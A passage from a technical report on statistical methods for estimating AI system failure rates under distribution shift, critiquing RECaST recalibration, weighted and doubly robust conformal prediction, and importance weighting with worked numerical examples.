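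RECaST doesn't need the source data, so an outside evaluator with a secret collection of dangerous prompts could give the developer the fitted classifier and keep the prompts, provided they can't be recovered from the classifier. Unlike reweighting by input, RECaST also allows for conditional shift, where the same conversation has a different chance of failure in deployment than in the evaluation.

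The recalibration uses only f(x) from each conversation, so two conversations with equal source log-odds always get the same prediction. For any fixed γ and positive δ, the predictions also keep the source model's ranking. If the red team never tried a certain kind of request and the classifier rates it as safe, RECaST cannot mark just that kind as dangerous, even if every graded example of it failed. Those failures can only raise γ or lower δ, which changes the predictions for all conversations.

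RECaST is also poorly suited to a change in the overall level of risk. Suppose deployment multiplies the odds of failure by ten for every conversation, which adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Then β must be 0.67 for a conversation with source log-odds of −7, 0.42 for one with −4, and −1.3 for one with −1. Because RECaST can only multiply the source log-odds, it has to model this constant shift as random variation in β.

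The usual correction is to estimate an intercept shift, a single number added to every case's score. *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction* (2026) uses this shift to adjust the overall risk level while preserving the scale and order of the source scores. *RECaST-Surv* (Bi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends RECaST to predict how long patients in clinical trials survive, and combines the intercept shift with RECaST's multiplier β. It replaces βf(x) with α + βf(x), where α is an intercept estimated from the trial's own control patients. A safety evaluator could add the same term to the log-odds of failure.

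Bi and colleagues also use γ to compare sources. They fit the method to each external dataset separately and weight the resulting predictions by 1/γ, since a small γ suggests that the source resembles the target. An evaluator with classifiers from several red teams could weight their predictions the same way. When targets arrive one after another, *Transfer Learning and Survival Analysis Methods with Biomedical Applications* (Hickey, 2024) uses an earlier target to form the prior for the next. A developer might do the same across releases if she believes that each resembles the last.

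### A floor under the predicted failure probability

The multiplier causes a more serious problem when failures are rare. Hickey and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but it follows mathematically from their yes/no model.

Suppose the source model rates a conversation as extremely safe, with log-odds of −20. If β is 1, the predicted failure probability is about two in a billion. If β is −0.5, the log-odds become +10 and failure is almost certain. Averaging over β, the prediction is therefore close to the chance that β is negative. For a Cauchy distribution with positive δ, that chance is

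P(β < 0) = (1/π) arctan(γ/δ) ≈ γ/(πδ) when γ is small compared with δ.

Less extreme source log-odds do not bring the average failure probability below this value, so the chance that β is negative is a floor for every conversation, however safe the source model rates it. To see why, compare a draw of β = b with one of β = −b, where b is positive. As the source log-odds move from minus infinity towards zero, the failure probability at b rises by exactly as much as the one at −b falls. Because δ is positive, draws near b are more common than draws near −b, so the average rises.

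When θ_S = (2, 0) and θ_T = (2, 1), the floor is 14.8%. When θ_T = (0, 2), β is negative half the time and every prediction is exactly 50%. The table gives the floor for several values of γ, with δ fixed at 1. The last column gives the number of conversations needed before the data favour γ = 0 over the stated γ by 20 to 1, assuming that the source model rates every conversation in the target sample as extremely safe and that none of them fails.

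| γ, with δ = 1 | Angle between coefficients | Lowest possible failure prediction | Clean target conversations for 20-to-1 evidence against this γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 14.8% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 3.2% | 93 |
| 0.01 | 0.57° | 0.32% | 940 |
| 0.001 | 0.057° | 0.032% | 9,410 |

The floor also limits the prediction sets. A 95% set can be {0} only if the predicted failure probability is at most 5%, which requires γ below about 0.16δ. With a larger γ, every 95% set is {0, 1}, and the developer learns nothing from it.

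A clean target sample lowers the floor only slowly. When the source model rates every conversation as extremely safe, the calculation is the same as for the binomial bound, with the floor in place of the failure rate. After 50 clean conversations, a floor of 5.8% still has one-twentieth the likelihood of no floor. For rare failures, the source model therefore adds little to what the developer would learn by counting failures in the target sample. A tight prior on γ would lower the predictions with less data, but the low failure rate would then come largely from the prior.

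Much of the floor is an artefact of giving every input the same distribution for β. In the linear case with normal inputs, that distribution should depend on f(x). The proof of the lemma uses β = δ + (x·r)/f(x), where x·r is independent of f(x). So for a given f(x), β is normal with mean δ and standard deviation ‖r‖/|f(x)|, which shrinks as the source model becomes more confident. The Cauchy distribution appears only after averaging over all inputs, including those where f(x) is close to zero and β can be very large.

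The difference can be large. With θ_S = (2, 0) and θ_T = (2, 1), an input with source log-odds of −7 has target log-odds of −7 plus a standard normal draw, so its true failure probability averages about 0.15%. RECaST with the correct δ and γ predicts about 15.5%, roughly a hundred times the true average.

Rare failures also violate the lemma's conditions. If f(x) is normal with mean zero, the log-odds are positive for half of all inputs, so the source model assigns those inputs a failure probability above 50%. A system that seldom fails has log-odds far below zero on almost every input. The ratio of two such log-odds is almost always positive, and its distribution isn't Cauchy.

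Summarising the draws by their median would hide the floor without solving the problem. Bi and colleagues use medians for their survival curves because a few extreme Cauchy draws could otherwise dominate the expected number of deaths. In the example with log-odds of −7, the median draw gives a failure probability of 0.09%. But the fitted model still implies that about 15.5% of such cases fail, because some draws give much higher probabilities that the median does not reflect.

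A better remedy would be to make the random effect additive. In the linear case, the target log-odds are exactly δf(x) plus a normal draw whose standard deviation, ‖r‖, does not depend on f(x). An additive model with an intercept could describe a system that fails rarely, and a very low risk predicted by the source model would stay low after recalibration. The developer would still need enough target data to estimate the intercept, and a target sample without failures shows only that the overall risk is not high.

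## How far does the coverage proof for random-effect recalibration reach?

The 95% that RECaST attaches to its prediction sets is a probability under a fitted model, so the sets may contain the true outcome more or less often than that. Hickey and colleagues give one proof of coverage (Theorem 3), along with simulations and a study of hospital records. The proof applies to a much simpler situation than any in which someone would need the method.

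### One input, and ever more labels

The theorem concerns a single input, x₀. Write f₀ = x₀·θ_S for the source model's prediction there, and μ = x₀·θ_T for the true target mean. The assumptions are:

- Outcomes are numerical, and in both populations they equal a weighted sum of the inputs plus normal noise.
- The analyst knows the source coefficients θ_S exactly, because the source sample is so large.
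- The analyst also knows σ, the size of the noise. Hickey and colleagues state this outright in their 2022 version, and the final version still uses σ in the interval.
- f₀ is not zero.
- The target sample consists of n independent outcomes, all at x₀, and the new case is at x₀ too.
- n grows without limit.

Under these assumptions, take the interval

β̃f₀ ± 1.96σ,

where β̃ is one draw from a Cauchy distribution with the estimated centre δ̂ and scale |γ̂|. Its coverage approaches 95%, and the same holds at any other level if one replaces 1.96 with the matching normal quantile. This is already a simplification, because the intervals that RECaST reports come from the quantiles of millions of simulated outcomes.

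The proof depends on what happens to δ̂ and γ̂. Write each multiplier as βᵢ = δ + γvᵢ, where vᵢ is a standard Cauchy draw. Hickey and colleagues maximise a likelihood that treats the multipliers as if someone had observed them, which amounts to fitting a straight line to yᵢ/f₀ against vᵢ. The slope is γ̂ and the intercept is δ̂:

γ̂ = Σ(vᵢ − v̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (f₀ Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²),

δ̂ = ȳ/f₀ − v̄γ̂.

At a fixed input the true ratio of target to source is a constant, μ/f₀, so the vᵢ are unrelated to the outcomes. The line is therefore a regression on random numbers, and its slope tends to zero. The slope shrinks quickly because Cauchy draws are so spread out that the sum of their squares grows roughly as n² rather than n. The average v̄ does not converge (the mean of n standard Cauchy draws has the same distribution as one draw), but its product with the slope still tends to zero. This leaves δ̂ ≈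 ȳ/f₀, which tends to μ/f₀. The draw β̃ then also tends to μ/f₀, the interval tends to μ ± 1.96σ, and a new outcome at x₀ falls inside it 95% of the time.

Nobody could compute these estimates, since they require the unobserved multipliers. Averaging over β, as RECaST itself does, would probably fix this. An estimator that did so should reach the same limits, because γ = 0 and δ = μ/f₀ reproduce the distribution of the outcomes exactly, but the published proof doesn't cover it.

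### The mean of the labels would do as well

A more serious limitation is that the source model contributes nothing to the result. An analyst with n outcomes at x₀ and a known σ could ignore the source and report ȳ ± 1.96σ. This interval has 94.4% coverage with 20 outcomes and becomes identical to RECaST's as n goes to infinity.

In the earlier example, θ_S = (2, 0) and θ_T = (2, 1). At x₀ = (1, 1), the source predicts 2 and the target mean is 3, so δ̂ tends to 1.5 and the interval tends to 3 ± 1.96σ. If the source coefficients were (−200, 0), an absurd model of the target, the source would predict −200 and δ̂ would tend to −0.015, but the interval would still tend to 3 ± 1.96σ. Theorem 3 holds for any source model whose prediction at x₀ isn't zero, however bad the model is, so it can't show that knowledge of the source has carried over to the target.

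It also does not cover any other input. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the analyst applies the multiplier of 1.5, learned at (1, 1), to the input (1, −1). The source again predicts 2, so the interval is still 3 ± 0.98, but the target mean is now 1, and coverage is about 2%.

Bi and colleagues say RECaST is meant to use the source model as a baseline when the target sample is too small to support its own model. The theorem instead assumes unlimited target data at one point and none anywhere else. In a safety evaluation, this would mean sending the system one prompt over and over and having reviewers grade every answer for harmfulness. The grades would eventually show how the system behaves on that prompt, with or without a red team's model. The theorem also applies only to numerical outcomes such as grades. Hickey and colleagues prove no counterpart for yes/no outcomes, the form most safety results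 take.

To show that a source model helps, a study would have to measure how many target labels it saves. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports such figures for an easier problem, estimating the average outcome in a target population rather than the outcome of each case. Prediction-powered inference averages the source model's predictions over many unlabelled target cases, then corrects that average using the model's errors on a few labelled ones. For mean income, the source model raised the effective sample size by 63% to 73%, making 200 labels equivalent to about 326 to 346. The correction is essential because predictions can track outcomes closely and still have the wrong mean. In a test on bicycle rentals, a model trained on 2011 data made predictions for 2012 that correlated at 0.953 with actual hourly demand, but their mean was 150 when the true mean was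 235. Coverage in these tests ranged from 88% to 99%, mostly at a nominal 95%, so the intervals were not always reliable.

### When the multiplier depends on the input

Outside the theorem, RECaST has to predict at many different inputs, and it treats β as an independent draw at each one. But β is the ratio g(x)/f(x), so x determines it. Suppose g equals f for most conversations and 3f for those in one uncommon language. Then β is 1 or 3, depending on the language. RECaST would learn one distribution for all conversations, concentrated near 1, and apply it to the uncommon language too.

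The ratio follows a Cauchy distribution exactly only for linear models with normal inputs. For other models, Hickey and colleagues use a first-order approximation, which replaces a curved function with the flat surface that touches it at one point and is accurate close to that point. Neural networks can compute sharply curved functions, and the argument doesn't limit how far the true ratio can then depart from a Cauchy distribution. Theorem 3 doesn't provide a limit either, because it assumes linearity.

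Even when both models are linear, RECaST's interval can miss nearly all outcomes at some inputs. If θ_S = (2, 0) and θ_T = (2, 1), then at the input (0, 1) the source predicts 0 and the target mean is 1. Any multiple of 0 is 0, so RECaST's interval is 0 ± 1.96σ whatever δ and γ are. If σ is fixed at a true noise level of 0.1, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, while nearly all outcomes lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

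Coverage is also too low for inputs close to this one. If the noise is negligible and δ and γ have the values from the lemma, the 95% interval extends 12.7γ|f(x)| to either side of δf(x). Its average coverage over normal inputs is exactly 95%, but coverage is only about 45% for the 8% of inputs whose source prediction is closest to zero, and above 99% for the rest. That 8% accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the misses.

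In practice, RECaST learns σ from the target sample. In the example, the target outcome equals f(x) plus the second input plus noise, and the second input is a standard normal draw that doesn't depend on f(x). RECaST can match this exactly with δ = 1, γ = 0 and σ slightly above 1. With enough target data, its estimates should approach these values, and the interval at (0, 1) becomes roughly 0 ± 2, which contains the outcome. The outcome at an input such as (0, 3) still falls outside its interval, as must happen for some inputs if coverage is 95% on average.

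So the fit that works best in the linear case has a constant multiplier instead of a random one. It is an ordinary regression of target outcomes on source predictions, with one slope and a constant error. That is a sensible way to recalibrate a model, but it doesn't use the heavy-tailed random effect.

### Coverage in the simulations

Hickey and colleagues' simulations drop the two least realistic assumptions by treating σ as unknown and giving every target case its own input. In the main set, the source and target models each have 50 coefficients. The source coefficients range from 0.75 to 5 in absolute value, and half are negative. Each target coefficient equals its source counterpart plus a normal error with variance 0, 0.25, 1 or 4. The source sample has 1,000 cases, and the target sample has 20, 40, 60, 100 or 250. The researchers repeated each combination 300 times and checked coverage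 on 250 new target cases each time. They tried RECaST with a regression and a small neural network as source models.

They then generated data in less convenient ways: from neural networks, from source and target coefficients at right angles (so the source prediction contains essentially no information about the target), and from a target model with three inputs the source lacked. The table gives the range of average coverage across all target sample sizes and both source models.

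| How the data arose | Outcome | Nominal coverage | Average observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, similar coefficients | Number | 95% | 94–98% |
| Linear models, unrelated coefficients | Number | 95% | 100% |
| Linear models, three inputs missing from the source | Number | 95% | 100% |
| Neural networks, similar or unrelated | Number | 95% | 100% |
| Logistic models, similar coefficients | Yes/no | 95% | 94–96% |
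| Neural networks, similar weights | Yes/no | 75% | 81–98% |
| Neural networks, unrelated weights | Yes/no | 75% | 81–100% |
| Logistic models, three inputs missing from the source | Yes/no | 75% | 80–100% |
| Logistic models, unrelated coefficients | Yes/no | 75% | 45–100% |

The results in the first row are good, even with as few as 20 target cases, but correct coverage doesn't make the predictions useful. RECaST can estimate the slope that relates target to source, but not the 50 separate changes in the coefficients. If each change has variance 4, their combined effect has a typical size of about √50 × 2, or 14, and RECaST's typical prediction error was 14 or 15 at every sample size. An ordinary linear model fitted to 100 target cases alone had an error of 0.71, about one-twentieth as large. With only 20 target cases, the target-only model did worse, with an error of 21 compared with 15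 for RECaST. Statisticians call it negative transfer when source data make predictions worse than target data alone would, and RECaST is clearly prone to it here once there are more target cases than coefficients.

Hickey and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as robust to negative transfer. Their main comparison is with a neural network fitted to the target sample alone, a weak baseline when the data come from a linear model. They acknowledge that the target-only models perform better when the sample is large and the populations differ greatly.

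In the next three rows, coverage is about 100% where it should be 95%. For neural-network data, Hickey and colleagues describe the intervals as wide, and argue that covering too much is safer than giving a narrow interval around the wrong value. Their tables don't include widths, but if prediction errors are normal, coverage that rounds to 100% requires an interval at least about 1.4 times as wide as a 95% interval, and it could be many times as wide.

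The 100% coverage for unrelated linear models is hard to explain. There too, γ = 0 with a suitable σ describes the target almost exactly and would give 95% coverage. Yet coverage stayed at 100% even with 250 target cases, so the diffuse priors or the sampling algorithm may have kept γ far too large.

Whether over-coverage is the safer error depends on what the user does with a wide set. A doctor who orders more tests whenever the interval is wide loses only time and money. For yes/no outcomes, though, a set with both labels always contains the truth, so a method that always returned both would have 100% coverage without using any data. Hickey and colleagues call a competing method's sets unhelpful for prediction when they reach 100% coverage in this way.

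RECaST's prediction sets can also be too narrow. In the worst case, the last row of the table, coverage varied erratically with the size of the target sample. The nominal level was 75%. For target samples of 20, 40, 60, 100 and 250 cases, coverage was 60%, 45%, 89%, 83% and 100% with the regression as source model, and 57%, 77%, 51%, 100% and 100% with the neural network. Most of the shortfalls occurred in small samples, which are the reason for using the method.

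Because the source model was irrelevant, predictions in this test were no better than coin tosses, and a set with a single label would be right about half the time. Coverage of 45% therefore means that almost every set held one label when it should have held both. Hickey and colleagues attribute the variable results to the difficulty of the problem, but that can't be the whole explanation. A one-label set at the 75% level is justified only if roughly 30 of the 40 target outcomes agree with the source model's prediction, or roughly 30 disagree. With an irrelevant source model, that happens by chance about once in 450 samples. The fault may lie more in the computation than in the model, but anyone who ran the published procedure would have received the same overconfident sets.

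Coverage also varied widely between repetitions in the rows where the average looks safe. For yes/no data from similar neural networks, average coverage with 20 target cases was 81%, above the nominal 75%, but the reported standard error across repetitions was 17 to 18 points. Many repetitions must have fallen below 75%, which matters because a developer gets only one target sample.

None of the logistic simulations with similar coefficients involved rare outcomes, such as a system failing once in 1,000 conversations. With coefficients of this size, the source log-odds are typically around 20 or −20, so most outcomes are almost certain and roughly half are positive.

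### The hospital study

For a test on real data, Hickey and colleagues used the eICU database of intensive-care records to predict which patients were in shock on admission. There were 45,945 patients from 156 hospitals, and only 700 had shock. They kept all 700 and drew 700 of the others at random. They assigned 80% of the hospitals to the source and divided the rest between a target training set and a target test set, each usually with 80 to 130 patients. They repeated the whole procedure 300 times.

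RECaST's sets generally had close to nominal coverage on these hospital splits. The published curve stops at 80% nominal coverage because the models gave very few patients a prediction more confident than that. Sets with 95% nominal coverage would therefore have contained both labels for nearly every patient.

A random split of hospitals is also a mild test, because the target hospitals differ from the source hospitals only by chance. Hickey and colleagues made the shift more systematic by splitting patients on age, sex or ethnicity. In one split, the target was all patients aged 51 or under. At a nominal 80%, RECaST's coverage ranged from 77% to 84% over four such splits and both source models. Coverage ranged from 67% to 78% for the target-only models, and from 70% to 75% for a source network with its last layer retrained on target data. This is the best evidence for RECaST, since the data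 are real, the target samples are small, and its coverage was closer to the nominal level than that of most competitors.

RECaST's ability to rank patients is weaker evidence, because RECaST normally preserves the source model's ranking. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with shock gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without shock. RECaST would therefore match the source model's AUC even if the recalibration had achieved nothing. Hickey and colleagues call its AUC near-optimal because it almost matched the source models' 0.70 and 0.71.

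The balancing step matters most for anyone who wants to apply these results to rare failures. Shock affected 1.5% of the patients in the database and 50% of those in the study. In the full database, a prediction set that always contained only "no shock" would have 98.5% coverage and miss every case. Balancing removes this problem, but a safety evaluator studying rare failures would still face it. Balancing also means that a target sample of 100 patients contains about 50 with shock, whereas an unselected sample of 100 would contain one or two on average, and none about 22% of the time.

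Balancing also distorts the predicted probabilities. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* examined logistic regression models trained on artificially balanced data. These models ranked patients no better than models trained on the original data, and they strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome, especially when it was very rare. In the shock study, balancing multiplied the odds of shock by about 65, so a predicted risk of 50% in the balanced data corresponds to 1.5% among all patients, and 90% to about 12%.

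Recalibrating on an unselected target sample would not undo this, because the correction needed is to subtract 4.2 from every patient's log-odds, and RECaST can only multiply them. A patient with source log-odds of 0 would keep a predicted risk of 50%, although the true risk is 1.5%, no matter how many target patients the hospital supplied. This problem could not show up in the study because its target samples were balanced as well. Red-team data have the same problem whenever testers search for failures and find many more than ordinary use would produce.

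### Several outcomes, and data that keep arriving

*Multivariate and Online Transfer Learning with Uncertainty Quantification* (Hickey, Williams and colleagues, 2024) extends RECaST to predict several outcomes for the same patient. It applies the method to periodontitis, a gum disease that can lead to tooth loss. Dentists need time and skill to measure the disease's effects, and some demographic groups have too few patients in the records to fit a separate model. A model fitted to everyone else may be wrong for these groups, so the paper treats each one as a target population.

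If two outcomes are predicted with separate sets that each have 95% coverage, the chance that both sets contain the true values can be as low as 90%. With ten outcomes, the chance that all ten do can be as low as 50%. Separate sets also ignore information when the outcomes are related, since a patient with one bad measurement is likely to have others. The extension therefore models the outcomes jointly. An evaluator who grades every conversation for several kinds of harm could use a joint model for the same reasons.

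The online version is for target data that arrive in sequence, as graded conversations would after a release. It again uses results from earlier data to form the prior for the next batch.

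## Can evaluation data be reweighted to match deployment inputs?

RECaST needs graded cases from the target population. Ungraded inputs are easier to get, since a developer with a beta test or an earlier release has logs of what users send. Importance weighting uses these logs to make the evaluation data resemble deployment. If a kind of input is three times as common in deployment as in the evaluation data, each evaluation case of that kind counts three times. This corrects only for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but a given input is equally likely to fail in both populations.

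### A weighted threshold

The first example had 19 calibration scores and a 90% threshold of 24. Suppose 20% of the source population are long agent sessions and the rest are short chats. Four of the 19 cases are long sessions, with scores of 15, 19, 21 and 24. In deployment, long sessions make up one third of inputs, so their importance weight is (1/3)/(1/5), or 1.67, and the weight of short chats is (2/3)/(4/5), or 0.83. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so a short chat can count as 1 and a long session as 2.

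Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. If the new input is a short chat, the total weight is 15 + 8 + 1 = 24, so the required weight is 21.6. Scores up to 21 have a combined weight of 20 and scores up to 24 have 22, so the threshold is 24. If the new input is a long session, the total is 15 + 8 + 2 = 25, the required weight is 22.5, and the threshold rises to 38.

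| Long sessions in deployment | Weight relative to a short chat | Threshold for a new short chat | Threshold for a new long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 33% | 2 | 24 | 38 |
| 50% | 4 | 24 | infinite |

The threshold is infinite whenever the new case's share of the total weight exceeds α. In the last row that share is 4/35, or 11.4%. The threshold jumps from 38 to infinity as soon as the relative weight passes 3, so a small error in the weights can determine whether the set is useful.

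To see why the weights are right, imagine the 20 cases in a bag, with no record of which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is the new one with probability 1/20. Under covariate shift, let p(z) be the source density of a case z, and w(x) the importance weight of its input, so that the target density is w(x)p(z). The joint density with case i as the new one is then

w(xᵢ) × p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z₂₀).

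The product of densities is the same whichever case is new, so case i is the new one with probability w(xᵢ)/Σw(xⱼ). The new score is therefore at or below the weighted 90% quantile of all 20 scores with probability at least 90%. Replacing the unknown score with infinity doesn't change whether it is at or below the quantile, because raising a score that is already above the quantile doesn't move the quantile.

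Tibshirani and colleagues call data weighted exchangeable if their joint density factors into a weight function for each case and a part that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. They prove that under covariate shift with overlap and known weights, marginal coverage in the target population is at least 1 − α for any sample size, model and score.

The weights are known when someone has chosen the probabilities that determine them. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) uses weighting to predict how patients would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. In a randomised trial, the researchers set each patient's chance of treatment, so they know the weights and the coverage guarantee holds exactly. A developer is in the same position if she chooses the probabilities for sampling test cases from deployment logs, for example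 by taking every agent session and one chat in ten.

*JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) applies known weights to a method that needs no separate calibration sample but guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α. It also runs the calculation in reverse, estimating the probability that a prediction's error exceeds a limit the user chooses. This is often more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a 90% prediction set that ranges from harmless to catastrophic doesn't help with that decision.

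### Learning the weights from a classifier

Most evaluations use prompts that somebody wrote or collected, with no sampling probabilities attached. The developer then has to estimate the weights. She pools test inputs with deployment inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If p̂(x) is the estimated probability that input x came from deployment, its weight is

ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)),

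up to a constant that cancels. A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4, 0.99 gives 99, and 0.999 gives 999. The weights are thus most fragile where the classifier is most confident.

On the aircraft-noise data, where a shift in inputs had cut the coverage of 90% intervals to 82.2%, the true weights brought average coverage back to 90.8%. Weights estimated by logistic regression and by a random forest, a more flexible classifier, both gave 91.0%. But this was an easy problem, with only five input variables and true weights of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even here the random forest sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case came from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Prompts are harder to reweight. If two sets of prompts were as easy to tell apart as those in *Curriculum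 Learning for Safety Alignment*, nearly every weight would be close to zero or enormous.

Errors in the weights can lower coverage. Suppose half of deployment inputs are long sessions, but the developer's weights are based on a share of one third. Weighted conformal prediction covers at least 90% of cases in the population that her weights describe. The real population differs from that one in one sixth of its cases, so real coverage could be as low as 90 − 16.7 = 73.3%. In general, coverage falls short of the target by at most half the average absolute difference between the estimated and the true weights, if both average to 1 over the source population. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) attributes a bound of this type to Lei and Candès. The developer can't compute the bound, because it depends on the true weights.

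She can make the estimation easier by assuming more about the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues consider a shift that changes the distribution of one simple variable but not the distribution of the inputs given that variable. For example, if deployment differs from the test only in its mix of languages, she needs one weight per language, not one per possible prompt. But this assumes that prompts within each language have the same distribution in both populations. She could detect a difference by training a classifier within each language to tell test prompts from deployment prompts.

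### Effective sample size and overlap

Weighting makes some cases count for little, which reduces the effective sample size. The usual formula is

n̂ = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

For the 19 calibration cases, the effective sample size n̂ is 17.1 when long sessions have a relative weight of 2, and 12.2 when the weight is 4. In the aircraft-noise experiment, coverage varied more between repetitions with weighting than without. Tibshirani and colleagues got the same spread when they ran the unweighted method, without a shift, on n̂ randomly chosen calibration cases, so the smaller effective sample explained all of the extra variation.

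The loss grows quickly with the size of the shift. If a feature follows a bell curve in both populations and its mean moves by d standard deviations, the share of the sample that remains is about e^(−d²). That is 37% for a shift of one standard deviation and 1.8% for a shift of two. The shares multiply across independent features, so a shift of half a standard deviation in each of 20 features leaves 0.7%, and 10,000 test prompts would be equivalent to about 67.

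As with correlated prompts, it is unsafe to put n̂ into the zero-failure bound. Suppose a system passes 1,000 test prompts, but only ten are of a kind that makes up half of deployment. Then n̂ is about 40, and the zero-failure bound is about 7%. But a system that fails on 26% of those prompts, and on no others, has a 5% chance of passing all ten, and its failure rate in deployment is 13%.

The effective sample size can also fail to reveal a lack of overlap. In Kaur's counterexample, the region of failures makes up 99% of deployment but only one in 100,000 test prompts, so a sample of 1,000 test prompts will almost certainly contain none from that region. Every prompt then has the same weight, and n̂ is 1,000, the full sample size.

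Weighted conformal prediction handles this case correctly if the weights are known. An input from the region has a weight of 99,000, compared with about 0.01 for each calibration case, so its share of the total weight is close to 100% and its set contains every outcome. The sets for 99% of deployment are therefore useless to the developer, but they do not mislead her. Lei and Candès's algorithm does the same where there is no overlap, giving an input with infinite weight the whole number line as its set.

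Limiting the classifier's probabilities to 0.99 can remove this protection, because it caps the weights at 99. With 1,000 calibration cases of weight 1, a completely unfamiliar input then has 99/1,099, or 9%, of the total weight. This is below 10%, so the input gets a finite 90% set, calibrated entirely on inputs of other kinds. A developer who uses such a limit should at least count how many deployment inputs reach it.

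### What can be guaranteed when the weights are unknown

*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that no method can give useful sets with guaranteed coverage in finite samples when both the weights and the outcome probabilities are unknown. Suppose a method used graded source cases and ungraded target inputs, and had 90% coverage under every covariate shift between continuous distributions. Anyone with one graded target case could then test the covariate-shift assumption by rejecting it if the case's outcome fell outside the set. This test would reject a true assumption at most 10% of the time. By a theorem of Shah and Peters, a test with that guarantee for all such distributions can't reject a false assumption more than 10% of the time either.

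If every outcome in the target population is close to some absurd value y, the assumption is false, but the test still rejects at most 10% of the time, so the set contains y at least 90% of the time. The method uses no target outcomes, so it would produce the same sets for an ordinary target. Since y could be almost any value, the set for an ordinary target must also contain almost any given value at least 90% of the time. If outcomes can be any number, the expected length of the set is infinite.

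Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove a similar result for PAC guarantees. If the sets must have a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, they must include almost any given outcome at least 90% of the time. Qiu et al. add that a similar result holds for discrete outcomes. If each label of a yes/no outcome were in 90% of the sets, both labels would be in at least 80% of them.

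Both groups therefore settle for asymptotic guarantees, under which coverage or confidence approaches the stated level as the samples grow. Yang and colleagues estimate the importance weights w(x) and also an outcome model m(x), the probability that a case with input x has a score at or below a candidate threshold. Their estimate of the threshold's coverage in the target amounts to

(average of m(x) over target inputs) + (average of w(x) × [hit − m(x)] over source cases),

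where "hit" is 1 if the case's score is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. They choose the lowest threshold for which this estimate reaches 1 − α. If the outcome model is right, its errors on source cases average to zero and the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the second average cancels whatever error the outcome model made on the target inputs. This property is called double robustness.

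When the outcome model and the weights are both somewhat wrong, their errors are multiplied together. Suppose half of deployment inputs are long sessions, and a threshold of 24 covers 95% of short chats and 80% of long sessions, so its true coverage is 87.5%. The developer's outcome model gives the correct coverage for short chats but 85% for long sessions, and her weights again put the share of long sessions at one third.

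| Method | Estimated coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| Weighting alone | 90.0% | 2.5 points |
| Both, with the formula above | 88.3% | 0.8 points |

Yang and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage is at most a multiple of the product of the two errors, plus a sampling term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Lei and Candès's method has a weaker form of double robustness, in which the loss depends on the smaller of the two errors. The developer can't use either result to calculate a bound for her own sample, because she doesn't know the errors and the sampling term contains an unspecified constant.

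In simulations with a nominal level of 90%, the recommended version of Yang and colleagues' doubly robust method had 90% coverage on both synthetic data and aircraft-noise measurements. Weighted conformal prediction had 97% and 99% coverage, mainly because it gave infinite intervals more than half the time on the synthetic data and more than 90% of the time on the real data. The doubly robust intervals are more usable, but they avoid infinite length by applying one threshold to all inputs. An unfamiliar input therefore gets a finite interval too, and the user loses the warning that an infinite one provides.

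Qiu and colleagues aim for a confidence statement, which suits a safety evaluation better. Their method, PredSet-1Step, estimates the target miss rate at each candidate threshold with the same kind of correction, then adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper confidence bound. It picks the tightest threshold such that the bound is below the tolerated miss rate there and at every looser threshold. The margin relies on the estimate being approximately normal, so one good model is generally no longer enough. The product of the two models' errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n, which happens if, for example, each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

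The proven rate of convergence is slow. The shortfall in confidence is typically of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the errors. If each error shrinks like n^(−0.3), the shortfall shrinks like n^(−0.05), so halving it takes a sample about a million times larger. Qiu and colleagues think the underlying bound can probably be improved, and their simulations are more encouraging. PredSet-1Step came reasonably close to its stated 95% confidence with 2,000 or more cases, while versions without the correction stayed below 90% even with 4,000. The ordinary PAC method, which ignores the shift, got worse as the sample grew, because more data concentrated its estimates around the wrong threshold.

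They also predicted which participants in a South African study would acquire HIV. The source was urban and rural communities, and the target was peri-urban communities where few people received treatment. The researchers hid the target outcomes while building the sets, then used them to check coverage. At a nominal 95%, PredSet-1Step covered 95.98% of 1,418 target participants, compared with 91.89% for the method that ignored the shift. This is a clear gain on real outcomes, but a single split of the data can't show whether the method succeeds 95% of the time. Newer work has not removed the basic requirements. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) still assumes that the true weights have an upper limit and that the estimated weights converge to them.

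The same correction can estimate a failure rate directly, with "the system fails" in place of "the score is at or below the threshold". Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, do this for any measure of loss when some target cases have known outcomes. They use those cases to make the estimate more precise and to test the assumption about the shift. If that assumption is false and the source covers only part of the target, their estimate can drift arbitrarily far from the truth as the sample grows.

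### Reweighting by outcome

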